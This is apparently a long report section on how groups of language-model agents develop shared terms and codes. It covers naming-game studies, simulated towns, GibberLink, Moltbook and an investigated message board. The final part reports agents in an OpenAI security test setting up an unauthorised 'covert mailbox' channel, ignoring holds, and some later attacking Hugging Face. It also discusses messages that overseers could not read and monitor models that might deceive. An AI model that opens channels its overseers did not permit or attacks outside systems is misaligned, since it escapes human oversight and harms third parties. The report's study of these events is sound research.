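Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Structure* that memory mattered more than alphabet size. Two copies of GPT-5.4-mini played 200 rounds with eight objects, each red or blue, circular or square, and small or large. The sender saw four of them and had to indicate one with two or three symbols that had no meaning at first. Both agents then learned which object it was. Their prompts told the sender to develop consistent conventions and the receiver to learn them, so people had asked for the code in this study too.

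All agents could see the last 20 rounds. Some also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after every round. The researchers varied how many different messages were possible, and these are the average success rates in the last 50 rounds:

| Possible messages | Last 20 rounds only | With a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 75% | 87% |
| 64 | 58% | 76% |

The averages come from eight runs with 8 possible messages and three runs each with 25 and 64, so the differences are suggestive at best. Having only eight messages for eight objects leaves no room for mistakes. If the sender uses one message for two objects, only one message remains free, and both agents have to discover which. With 25 possible messages, the sender can pick almost any unused one and start again.

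With 64 messages, agents without a notebook lost track of what each one meant. Showing them 40 rounds instead of 20 did not help, but a pair with notebooks reached 94 per cent when it could see only the last ten rounds. A single line in a notebook, such as "AB means the small red circle", replaces all the rounds the agent needed to work out that meaning.

Only some kinds of memory helped. With 27 possible messages, agents did best, at 83 per cent, when the program kept a shared table of past successes for both of them. Agents with no notes scored 66 per cent, while those with a list of ten separate entries scored 53 per cent because outdated entries piled up and contradicted one another. Adding a note for general principles lowered the score further. By about round 30, this note had usually settled into advice already in the prompt, such as reusing whatever had worked.

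Agents that kept their own notebooks had a different problem. Senders sometimes reused an established message for a new object, which made the receiver's notes wrong. This kind of inconsistency would keep a weaker model from inventing a code in GlossoGen. The shared table's success may also help explain why the postmortem mattered in GlossoGen, since both let the agents work from one account of what had happened.

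Most of these codes were lists. In the clearest exception, the sender's notebook began "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square" and included an instruction to give colour and shape first, and size only if necessary. That pair succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Colour and shape alone fit two objects, the target and one of the other size, and the second object is among the other three candidates three times in seven. A receiver that guessed in those cases would be right 11 times in 14 overall, or 79 per cent, so the occasional mention of size probably helped.

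A list is manageable with only eight objects, and nobody had to teach the code to a newcomer. More structure appeared in *Searching for Structure*, where language models passed their words on through iterated learning. GlossoGen's codes had to cover more varied situations, and they had structure before anyone tested whether newcomers could learn them. This suggests that needing a wide range of messages can create some of the same pressure toward structure as passing a code on to new learners.

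### Premises 2 and 3 for current models

Premise 2 requires that another code do at least as well as human language, and only three of the five experiments can test it:

| Experiment | Did people ask for a code? | Could the agents use English? | Advantage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | no, but long messages carried a price | yes | less time per patient |
| Carmeli and colleagues | yes | yes | 89% against 79%, at ten characters |
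| *When LLMs Develop Languages* | yes, and they selected the shortest | yes | 3 to 6 times fewer tokens |
| Anand and colleagues | yes | no | no comparison |
| Talebirad and colleagues | yes | no | no comparison |

In all three experiments, the code beats English because long messages are penalised. Without that penalty, English scores 97 per cent in the flags experiment, so a code could improve on it only slightly. Premise 2 is therefore true of current models when λ, the penalty for length in the earlier formula, is high enough. But English already has shorter forms that save much of the same length, so a team of agents that stops at "blue front 2" loses very little by not developing a code.

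Learning a code that both sides settle on (premise 3) used to take thousands of training rounds and often required passing gradients between the networks. The strongest language models can now do it in several rounds of conversation, with no change to their weights. The small model in Talebirad's experiments struggled for 200 rounds with eight coloured shapes, but those agents could not discuss the problem. The two experiments differ in both capability and discussion, so comparing them doesn't show which mattered more, although GlossoGen found that agents needed both.

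Models will keep getting more capable whether or not developers make any decision about codes. Developers can control discussion more easily, since they choose whether agents can confer, what they can write down and who else reads it. But agents that work in teams generally need to plan together, and a team that can't discuss its mistakes will be worse at its job as well as less able to invent abbreviations. Once one team has a code, keeping the next team from conferring may not stop it from using that code, because newcomers can learn it from the messages alone.

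## Populations of language models that coin shared terms

GlossoGen's agents had a reason to shorten their messages and could discuss how to do it. Groups of language models also come to share words when nobody penalises long messages, and sometimes when the agents have no information that they belong to a group. Since the 1990s, researchers have used a simple naming game to study how groups can come to share words.

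### The naming game

Luc Steels built the original naming game to test whether a language can organise itself, according to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*. In 2006 Baronchelli and four colleagues, including Steels, reduced it to a few rules. Each agent starts with an empty list of words for the same object. In each round, two agents meet as speaker and hearer. The speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it to its list.

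Four agents might name a new tool like this:

| Round | Speaker and hearer | Word | Ann's list | Ben's list | Cal's list | Dee's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann to Ben | dax (invented) | dax | dax | empty | empty |
| 2 | Cal to Dee | wug (invented) | dax | dax | wug | wug |
| 3 | Ben to Cal | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax | wug |
| 4 | Cal to Ann | dax | dax | dax | dax | wug |
| 5 | Ann to Dee | dax | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax |
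| 6 | Dee to Ben | dax | dax | dax | dax | dax |

In round 4, Cal chose at random between two words. If Cal had said "wug", Ann would have added it, and the group could have ended up with "wug" instead. Agents saw only their partner's word and didn't count how many others used it.

The 2006 paper found that in large groups, several words compete for a while before one takes over very quickly. Baronchelli describes a test with people that he ran with Damon Centola in 2015. They showed pairs of people the same face and rewarded them for giving it the same name. One name spread to the whole group when anyone could meet anyone, but different names could survive in different parts of the network when people could meet only certain others.

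### Twenty-four language models and ten letters

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a version of the game. Groups usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each round, two agents picked at random each chose a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; if not, both lost 50. Agents that choose at random match one time in ten, so at first each loses an average of 35 points per meeting (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35).

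Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, with the letters both players picked and the points scored. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and asked which letter Player 1 should pick. It did not mention a group, although the agent's partner kept changing. The researchers shuffled the available letters for every choice, so the agents could not agree just by picking the first one listed.

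Whole groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by the 15th "population round", a unit that grows with the number of agents. Groups running on Llama 2, the least advanced of the four models, took longer. Groups of 200 agents needed about as many population rounds to agree, and groups could also agree when the list had all 26 letters.

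### A preference that no single agent has

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, whereas each would have won about equally often if the winner were decided by luck alone. Sometimes this was because individual agents already preferred the winning letter. For example, when agents could pick from the whole alphabet, their groups always settled on A.

But groups also developed preferences that their members did not have. In one test where the only options were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked Q 49.2 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. After one meeting, agents still had no overall preference. An agent that had matched its partner nearly always kept its letter, and one that had not nearly always switched to its partner's.

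The preference appeared in the third meeting. An agent that had played M and seen Q, then switched to Q and seen M, went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. Other agents then met M more often, so it succeeded more often and gained still more users.

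Lewis thought that people settle on the option that stands out, while Skyrms gave chance the main role. Here M stood out only to agents with a certain history, and chance still affected the outcome, since the preferred letter did not win every time. A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would have found no preference for M.

Group size matters too. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up study by Flint and colleagues, who used eleven pairs of competing words. Interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create a new one or reverse it. To study large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the language models with simple simulated agents that chose words with the same probabilities. Whether the result still counts as a norm depends on a threshold group size, which ranged from two agents to around ten thousand across models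 and word pairs. Under Lewis's definition, a convention needs an alternative that the group could have adopted just as readily, so an outcome forced by inherited preferences is a shared habit and hardly a convention.

### One agent in 48, or two in three

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a group would give up its letter. They started with groups that had already agreed on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. Similar experiments with people suggest that about 25 per cent of the group can change everyone else's choice.

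Among language models, the share of newcomers needed to change a group's established letter ranged from 2 to 67 per cent. The lowest share was in groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, where 2 per cent is a single agent. The highest was in Llama 2 groups, which sometimes switched only when the newcomers were the majority. A letter that groups tended to prefer was harder to replace. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less popular letter switched without any outside pressure.

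In some groups, then, one agent that never switches terms could change the term everyone else uses. An attacker might use this to introduce a term. A developer could also keep a word's ordinary meaning in use by adding agents that always use it that way, but would first have to find out how many such agents it takes with a given model.

The game leaves out much of language, though. The agents chose letters from a list the researchers gave them, so they invented no words. The letters named nothing, because the prompt called them actions and mentioned no object. The agents therefore developed a convention but not a code, which would need meanings. They also earned points directly for matching, whereas most groups have to agree on words while doing something else.

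### What agents could remember and earn

Emergence, the New York company behind the headlines of September 2026, gives its agents much more to do. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's simulated town, which has a town hall, a library, shops and a police station, and receives real news and New York's weather. An agent can use more than 120 tools, some only in certain places. For example, it can vote at the town hall but not at the library.

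Each agent has three kinds of memory. The platform keeps a dated log of what the agent has seen, said and done, which the agent can search. The agent also writes a diary and keeps a record of its relations with each of the others, including how much it trusts them. A phrase can therefore last much longer than in the naming game, where it disappears from an agent's memory after five meetings.

Agents must maintain their resources, or they gradually lose the ability to act. Emergence added a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system for the second season, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). Agents earned and spent an internal currency, and they could lose reputation.

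The second season ran for 16 days in eight worlds with ten agents each. Seven worlds used one model each: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth used a mixture of models.

### Cold reads and clean nulls

Nobody told the agents to coin expressions or rewarded them for it, as Baronchelli points out. Some of those they came up with spread widely. The counts below come from Fernández de Lis, and the meaning of the last expression from Baronchelli:

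| Expression | Local meaning | World | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold read | an independent check that settles a dispute | mixed | 1,472 |
| name-first | taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | Claude | 1,065 |
| clean null | a verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | GPT | 863 |
| the ledger remembers | what you do now will count against you later | Mistral | nearly 5,000 |

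SmarterArticles links the last phrase to an agent running on Mistral's model and reports slightly more than 5,000 uses of it. In the GPT world, "clean null" was used 863 times in 16 days, or about five times per agent per day if all ten agents were active throughout, so the term was familiar but far from present in every message.

All four expressions concern evidence, responsibility or reputation. SmarterArticles suggests this is because agents with trust scores have more occasion to develop words for trust. If so, the designers influenced the vocabulary without asking for any of it, and a town with no reputation system might produce less of this jargon, or jargon about something else.

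The counts show that the expressions spread, but not that they helped. An agent may repeat a striking phrase just because the phrase is in its memory. To find out whether "cold read" was useful, an experimenter could replay part of a world with every "cold read" replaced by "independent check" and see whether the agents settled their disputes more slowly.

### Messages that researchers could not follow

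Emergence's researchers also estimated the share of messages they could not understand. In the first days of the simulation, it rose to nearly 55 per cent in the Gemini world, 50 per cent in the GPT world and more than 40 per cent in the Claude world. It reached 20 per cent with DeepSeek and stayed below 5 per cent for almost the entire run with Qwen and Mistral. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

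"The ledger remembers", the most common of the four expressions, is linked to a model whose messages were nearly all readable. So a group can share a lot of jargon without becoming hard to follow, at least when the jargon is a clear metaphor.

These percentages measure what the company's own researchers could understand, which depends heavily on the conditions. Someone who reads a single message from the fourth day lacks everything the agents have said since the first. A reader who had followed the town from the start would probably understand more. Running the same test on people would give a useful comparison, because an outsider reading the messages of ten engineers who had spent a week on one project might be lost just as often.

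A stricter test would be to have several readers independently restate each message in plain English. A message would count as readable if their versions matched each other and what the agents did next. This would also catch messages that readers wrongly believe they understand.

A DeepSeek agent wrote, "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted." Fernández de Lis lists this sentence among the phrases that the researchers could not decipher. SmarterArticles replies that its parts can be understood, since demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset and "ghosted" is ordinary internet slang. The agent may have meant that a charge on idle money, combined with agents' memories of who had paid, would control the flow of money and that nobody could evade it. That reading makes sense in a town with a central bank, but another might too. The only way to confirm it is to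 see what the agents built or voted for afterwards.

### English grammar, local meanings

Both phrases are jargon, so the agents did not have "a language of their own" by the definitions used here. "Clean null" follows English word order, with the adjective before the noun, and scientists already use "null result" when a test finds no effect. "Cold" often means "without preparation", as when an actor reads an unfamiliar script aloud, so it suits a check by somebody who was not involved.

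The agents called independent reviewers "cold hands", and Baronchelli notes that some of their expressions became patterns for making others. A Claude agent described a document that had survived three reviews as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Combining old parts into new messages is part of the test for a language, but the agents used English rules to do it, so a reader who learns what "cold" means in that town can work out the rest.

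Baronchelli also concludes that nobody has shown that the agents are hiding their conversations on purpose. Fernández de Lis reports deliberate deception in the worlds, but agents can deceive each other in plain English. Connecting the deception with the jargon would require showing that the agents used more jargon when they were lying.

Northeastern Global News consulted a linguist for *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026), which likewise describes familiar words used in unfamiliar ways. According to SmarterArticles, Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, argues that people can observe what agents write without understanding it. Familiar words may even make this problem worse, because a supervisor who sees "cold read" may think of a fortune-teller's trick, or of a quick first look, and carry on without asking.

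### One run of each world

Emergence ran each world once, so the differences between models are hard to interpret. In the naming game, the same model settled on different letters in different runs, and anyone who saw only one run would have mistaken its letter for the model's favourite. The gap between Gemini's 55 per cent and Qwen's 5 per cent may come from the models themselves or from one talkative agent in the first few days whose style the others copied.

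Emergence ran the first season for 15 days with older models, again with one world per model. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that the Grok world lost all its agents within four days. Grok's worlds therefore failed at about the same point in both seasons, so some outcomes may be repeatable. But the two seasons used different versions of Grok, and two failures don't show how often a world will develop jargon.

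The company also studied its own platform. SmarterArticles found that, as of 23 September 2026, Emergence had published the agents' profiles, the configuration files and interactive replays of the worlds, but had announced and not yet released the full record of the agents' tool use. Without that record, outsiders could not properly check the percentages or the meanings Emergence assigned to the expressions.

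### Names traced through 2.56 million messages

In December 2026 Baronchelli and colleagues published a preprint that tracked newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and from Moltbook, the message board for AI agents. Most names stayed local, and only a few came into wider use. About half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first two weeks appeared again in April or later.

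This result shows that language models coin terms easily but get others to use them much less often. The counts from Emergence World may give a different impression because a list of the most successful expressions leaves out those that an agent used a few times and nobody copied.

Agents in the simulated towns also named programs. An agent could write a new tool and propose it to the town, and once the others had voted for it, any agent could run it by name. Agents built 50 tools, 29 of which had at least eight users among their town's ten agents. In the town where agents said "clean null" for a claim that had been properly tested and showed no effect, one agent made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool.

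A person who reads that code has to know what the tool counts as a proper test. This is easier to find out than what an agent means in conversation, because the tool has to apply its rule the same way every time, and an inspector could read the program or try it on a few examples. But if the spoken phrase and the code come to mean different things, agents may trust a "clean null" from the tool for reasons that the tool never checked.

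### Six objects with nothing to describe

In a controlled experiment from the same preprint, groups of ten agents played a guessing game about six identical objects. Agents running on Qwen labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. These words stood for objects, unlike the letters in the naming game, so the agents were developing a code.

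In a follow-up with 20 new groups, the researchers compared the words agents used in the last 20 rounds. Two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for two agents from different groups.

To calculate the second figure, the researchers matched the objects of different groups in whatever way produced the most agreement. They did this because the objects were all alike, so it would not matter if one group happened to call object 1 "red" and object 2 "green" while another did the reverse. If every group had used the same six words with the same consistency, the matching would have brought the second figure close to the first. It was still 16 per cent, which suggests that the groups differed in the words they chose and not only in which object got which word.

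Agreement within a group was only 63 per cent, much lower than in the naming game, where whole groups settled on one letter, though the agents here had to keep six meanings apart. But this experiment has an advantage over the towns because it compares groups. In a town that runs on one model, all the agents share both that model and a history, so the town alone cannot show whether a phrase comes from the model's habits or from the group. If the words in this experiment had come only from Qwen's habits, agents from different groups would have agreed about as often as agents from the same one.

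### The premises when nobody rewards brevity

Among language models under no pressure to be brief, the best-supported kind of novelty is ordinary words with private meanings. The 20 groups show that this result can be repeated and depends on the group, and the towns show that something similar happens outside a game. Unreadable strings like GlossoGen's have so far appeared only when long messages were penalized.

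The evidence is strongest for premise 3, that learning can find a new code and that both sides can settle on it. The agents' weights did not change. In the naming game, a short memory of earlier meetings was enough for the agents to agree on a name, though none of them led the group or could see all of it.

Premise 2, that another code does at least as well as human language, is harder to judge. In the game with six objects, the premise holds by design, because English has no established names for things that look exactly alike, and "red" is as good as any other word. In the towns, ordinary English could have replaced the jargon. "Clean null" has 10 characters and "verified absence of a signal" has 28, so the jargon saves some effort, but nobody has measured whether towns with more jargon worked better. Almost all messages in the Qwen and Mistral worlds stayed readable.

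As for premise 4, training on human text still anchored the models' spelling and grammar, but the meanings of particular words could change. A penalty for unlikely English would not have prevented this, because "red" and "cold read" are both likely English. Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions, which for "red" would mean recording which object the other agent picks when it reads the word.

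## GibberLink, Moltbook and the Hugging Face message board

Emergence could trace every message in its towns to the agent that wrote it. Outside such simulations, people often first have to find out who wrote a strange message and who decided on the code. The answer was different in each of three episodes that became public in 2025 and 2026.

### Two voice assistants that switch to tones

In a video from February 2025, two voice assistants discuss a hotel booking by phone. Once they identify each other as AI, they switch from English to bursts of sound, which TechRadar's *Two AI chatbots speaking to each other in their own special language* compares to the noise of an old modem.

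Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built the system, GibberLink, at a London hackathon run by the voice company ElevenLabs. They wondered, according to ElevenLabs, why agents that phone each other should spend time and money on imitating human speech. A call has four steps:

1. Both agents start in English. Each has instructions from the developers and a small program that it can run.
2. Each agent looks for signs that the other is an AI, such as its timing and phrasing.
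3. One agent proposes GibberLink mode. The instructions, which the developers published in *Gibberlink*, tell an agent to run the program only if the other side is an AI and has agreed to switch.
4. The program ends the voice call and starts ggwave, software by Georgi Gerganov that sends data as sound. The language models then continue the same conversation.

In ggwave, different pitches stand for different patterns of bits. With 16 pitches, one tone can carry four bits (2⁴ = 16), and two tones can carry the eight bits that computers commonly use for a letter. Like Morse code, the tones can spell out a message in any language. The developers suggest playing the video to ggwave's public web page, so a listener with a browser can read what the agents are sending.

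GibberLink is therefore an entirely human-written protocol. The agents decided only when to switch to it. They could not have sent tones without the developers' program, just as a model that reads and writes text cannot start sending vectors.

The advantage over speech is also unclear. ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* quotes an employee who called the protocol "80% more efficient" but does not specify what it saves. TechRadar could not tell whether the tones were faster than speech. The developers argued that the protocol lowers costs because a computer needs less powerful hardware to decode tones than to interpret a voice.

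### Published protocols

Engineers usually design and publish the efficient codes that machines use. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) mentions Google's Agent2Agent, a 2025 protocol that lets agents coordinate directly, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and increasingly to each other.

Publishing a protocol avoids the main difficulty in premise 3, that sender and receiver must settle on the same code. Chauhan and Bera's robots, which had learned their own codes, usually failed with partners from other training runs. Agents from two companies can work together the first time they meet if both follow a published protocol. A developer who wants shorter messages can also design a code that the developer can decode, which leaves less reason to let agents invent one. But a protocol that fixes the format of a message may still allow free text, where agents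 could develop jargon.

### A proposal for a language

Moltbook, the message board for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of alarming posts, and the headlines resembled those about Facebook's chatbots in 2017. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) quotes one post that began "Should we create our own language that only [AI] agents can understand?" Another asked why agents communicated in English at all.

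Both viral posts were in English. They show that a person or program had the idea of a new language, but people have proposed many languages that nobody ever spoke. To show that agents were using a private language, someone would need messages written in it and evidence that other agents acted on them, and the posts contained neither.

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked into three of the most popular screenshots. He traced two of them, including the proposal for a new language, to people marketing messaging apps for AI agents. A bot that asks for a private channel is good advertising for such an app. The third screenshot, about private communication, showed a post that may never have appeared on Moltbook. Kahn reports more firmly that the post did not exist.

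### Who could post as an agent

Stewart's findings cover only a few posts, but security flaws made the authorship of every post uncertain. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found he could pose as any agent and edit any existing post. Jameson O'Reilly, another security researcher, suspected that people had written some of the most popular posts, but told The Verge that this was "close to impossible to measure" (*Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*).

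The number of agents was misleading too. Wiz found about 1.5 million agent accounts but only about 17,000 human owners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* puts the average at about 88 agents per person. But Nagli said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes those, the other owners averaged about 29 each.

A person could also influence a post without writing it. Owners told their agents how to behave, and Moltbook's instructions suggested starting a discussion about the life of an AI agent. Many agents ran on a schedule and decided for themselves whether to post. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) therefore overstates human control when it quotes Cobus Greyling, whose company builds agents for businesses, as saying that nothing happens there "without explicit human direction". But the agents had been trained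 on science fiction and Reddit. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that an agent asked to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment with familiar ideas about AI.

### What the timing of posts reveals

Li tried to separate scheduled posts from posts that people had prompted. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, woke them every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each agent Li calculated:

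*coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap*

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3. Li takes a score below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was following its schedule, and a score above 1 as a sign that a person was intervening. Among the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5 per cent scored below 0.5 and 36.8 per cent scored above 1.

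Li then identified the first agent to post on each of six popular themes, including consciousness, a new religion and secret languages. None of the six was clearly acting without human direction. But the first to mention a secret language had posted too rarely to classify, so Li could not tell whether a person had directed it.

A second test weakly supports the opposite conclusion. After the security breach, Moltbook closed for a few days, and owners had to reconnect their agents when it reopened. Posts hostile to humans then became about a third as common, which Li takes as a sign that people had been promoting them. The share of posts about secret languages hardly changed, so by the same reasoning those posts depended less on people.

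The search terms make both results hard to interpret. Li searched for phrases such as "secret language" and "AI-to-AI", which would also match advertisements for messaging apps, and the share of promotional posts rose from 20.1 to 28.0 per cent after the site reopened. The search also finds posts *about* a secret language but would probably miss messages written in one.

Moltbook was also a poor place for two agents to work out a code. When one agent commented on another's posts, the second commented on the first's posts only about 1% of the time. The pairs in GlossoGen, by contrast, worked together to treat one patient after another. Agents on Moltbook coined names, and a few of these spread, but new names within English are much easier to adopt than a new language.

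### A board that nobody had approved

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer security skills. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Around 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found when OpenAI let them examine the records over six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents’ reasoning and actions. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research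 model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts let the investigators establish who wrote the messages, which nobody could do for Moltbook. They picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. They also read agents' reasoning as some of the conventions spread.

### Names, labels and return addresses

The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that posted it was stuck on a task involving a program with "PhaseOne" in its name and wanted ideas. The "zz" has no meaning, but Wijk and colleagues believe agents used it to put their messages at the top of the store's list, which was in reverse alphabetical order. Other agents copied the prefix, and within three hours 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages.

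About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task asked the founder for its notes. The main parts of its message were:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| zz | moves the message to the top of the list |
| ASK | marks it as a question |
| PHASEONE[big]_TO_PHASEONE10841 | names the sender and the receiver |
| OS0829 | apparently gives the time, 08:29 |
| CAN_YOU_SHARE_PRIOR_FULL_NOTES | makes the request |
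| REPLY_zzANSWER_PHASEONE[big] | tells the receiver how to label its answer |

The bracketed word replaces part of the name that OpenAI removed before publication. Wijk and colleagues do not explain "OS", but another agent posted a note marked OS2113 at 21:13.

Agents chose their own names, usually from their tasks. PHASEONE[big] picked its name to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841. Three agents that probably shared a task called themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. Names therefore also helped agents identify others that might be working on the same problem.

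The labels and return addresses formed a protocol because they governed how agents replied as well as what words they used. Most labels were English words, such as ANSWER, IDEA, OFFER and URGENT, though agents shortened some to forms like Q, R and URG. The rest of a message was usually English in the style of a telegram, with technical terms and few small words. The limit on message length may have encouraged this style.

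One convention that spread among the agents was the mailbox, a folder for an agent's own messages. An agent created and announced one on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, 23619E had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too crowded. According to the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, 23619E recognized that this was not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one. Minutes later it tried to leave a message in a colleague's mailbox and found that the colleague did not have one. By 11 July other agents had put messages in 23619E's mailbox, and the colleague had made one too. Another agent looked at a third agent's mailbox seven minutes after it appeared and copied the idea.

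Two agents each invented a mailbox, probably because both had learned about email from human text. The idea was good, but the first attempt failed because other agents didn't know to use the mailbox.

### HOLD, VETO and RESETWATCH

As more agents changed the same files, they began to use a few words to avoid interfering with each other's work. An "owner" was responsible for a file or a job. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to ask them to break off what they were doing, and VETO to block a proposal. These meanings are close to the words' ordinary meanings in an office or a software team.

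In one team, a shared file that agent B owned disappeared, and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to upload it because the team allowed only B to change the file. D checked how long another agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody vetoed it. B later thanked D for taking over and promised to hold its own changes. In its reasoning, D called the earlier case a "precedent", the kind of guide that Lewis expected people to follow.

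A veto could also stop an agent. One agent was considering emailing a researcher to request access to some data, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first agent's reasoning then included "Clear VETO, do not email." This suggests that the veto influenced the first agent's decision, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment with random messages would give, because the agent had already doubted whether the email was appropriate.

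The system did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, then went ahead when none arrived. Others ignored a HOLD. Agents on this board often could not expect each other to respect these words, which limited how far the words were conventions.

RESETWATCH is closer to a new word. Agents' computers sometimes went back to an earlier state, and the agents lost their memory of what had happened since. An agent called MIFF46393 coined the term while reporting one of these resets. Another agent, NEWSIG, later used it to name a system that posted regular signals to the board, so that a gap would show when a reset had occurred. The word joins two English words, like "Surfdog" in the picture experiments. It also became part of a tool, as "clean null" did in Emergence's town.

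Messages stayed on the board when an agent lost its memory. One agent found messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

### Signed messages and encoded files

Anyone on the board could use any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action. Soon afterwards, agents began to sign important messages with a standard cryptographic method. An agent posts a public key beside its name and keeps the matching private key to itself. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check the signature with the public key.

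The first key appeared at 07:33 and the nineteenth at 09:50. By the end of the day the 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature proves only that the message came from whoever posted the key, and that agent could have taken someone else's name from the start.

A signature looks like 86 random characters, so it could be mistaken for part of a secret language. The same is true of the files. About 1.05 million of the board's 1.2 million entries (87 per cent) were pieces of files, and most of these were strings of letters and digits that no person could read. Agents had split up the files and written them in Base64, a standard code that people had designed decades earlier for turning data into text. The investigators' software decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified.

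### How far the investigators could read the board

The English labels were a great help because the investigators could sort messages into questions, results and other types by searching for words such as ASK and RESULT. But to understand the content, they usually needed to know what the agent had been doing when it sent the message.

The investigators first took the name PHASEONE for a stage in a large project and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent. "Poisoned" was a local term for an agent that had seen an answer it believed would disqualify it, a meaning nobody could guess from the ordinary word. The investigators never worked out the meaning of two expressions in one message, one of which was "binding the forge".

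Other agents often understood such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents had a shared background, since they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. The earlier vision-language experiments also supported this explanation.

The investigators also relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the agents on the board, to read the records. The copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and the investigators could not rule out that the copies had been deceptive. A model that shares the agents' background may understand them better, but people then have to decide how far to trust its summaries.

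Wijk and colleagues do not estimate what share of the messages a person could understand. An experimenter could test this by asking people to restate messages in plain English and comparing their versions with what the writer meant, since the transcripts often include the writer's reasoning.

There is also little sign that agents chose their wording to stop people from understanding them. The channel was unauthorised, and one agent called it a "covert mailbox" in its reasoning, but starting a message with ASK or HELP does little to hide its meaning. Searches of the transcripts found that agents rarely considered how to avoid detection by people, although AI carried out those searches too.

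### What was new, and what remains unknown

| | Who made the code | Best evidence | Could people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GibberLink | its developers, using Gerganov's software | published instructions and program | yes, with free software |
| Moltbook's private language | nobody is known to have made one | posts that proposed it | the proposals were in English |
| Hugging Face message board | agents, from English and existing technical standards | messages matched to agents' reasoning and actions | often, but with a lot of context |

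The message board is the best-documented case of agents developing conventions outside an experiment about language. As far as is known, nobody asked for these conventions, and the agents used them in real work. But most of the conventions consisted of English words, and the least readable parts used formats that people had already designed. The agents had jargon and a protocol, but the published messages can be explained without a new grammar.

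The agents on the message board could have moved further from English. Like GlossoGen's agents, they ran on capable models, could discuss their methods and had limited space. They may have stayed close to English because hundreds of new agents, with many different tasks, joined on 10 and 11 July. Newcomers who might help would not have understood a code like "@D8fB", while a label such as ASK needed no explanation. This is only a guess, because there was no second board without newcomers to compare.

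Wijk and colleagues also could not establish how much the coordination helped. Agents used discoveries that others passed on, but the rest of their organising may have distracted them from their goals. It therefore remains untested whether the conventions worked as well as ordinary English, as premise 2 requires. The records were also incomplete, since the investigators estimate that they had just over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board, and agents exchanged some messages elsewhere.

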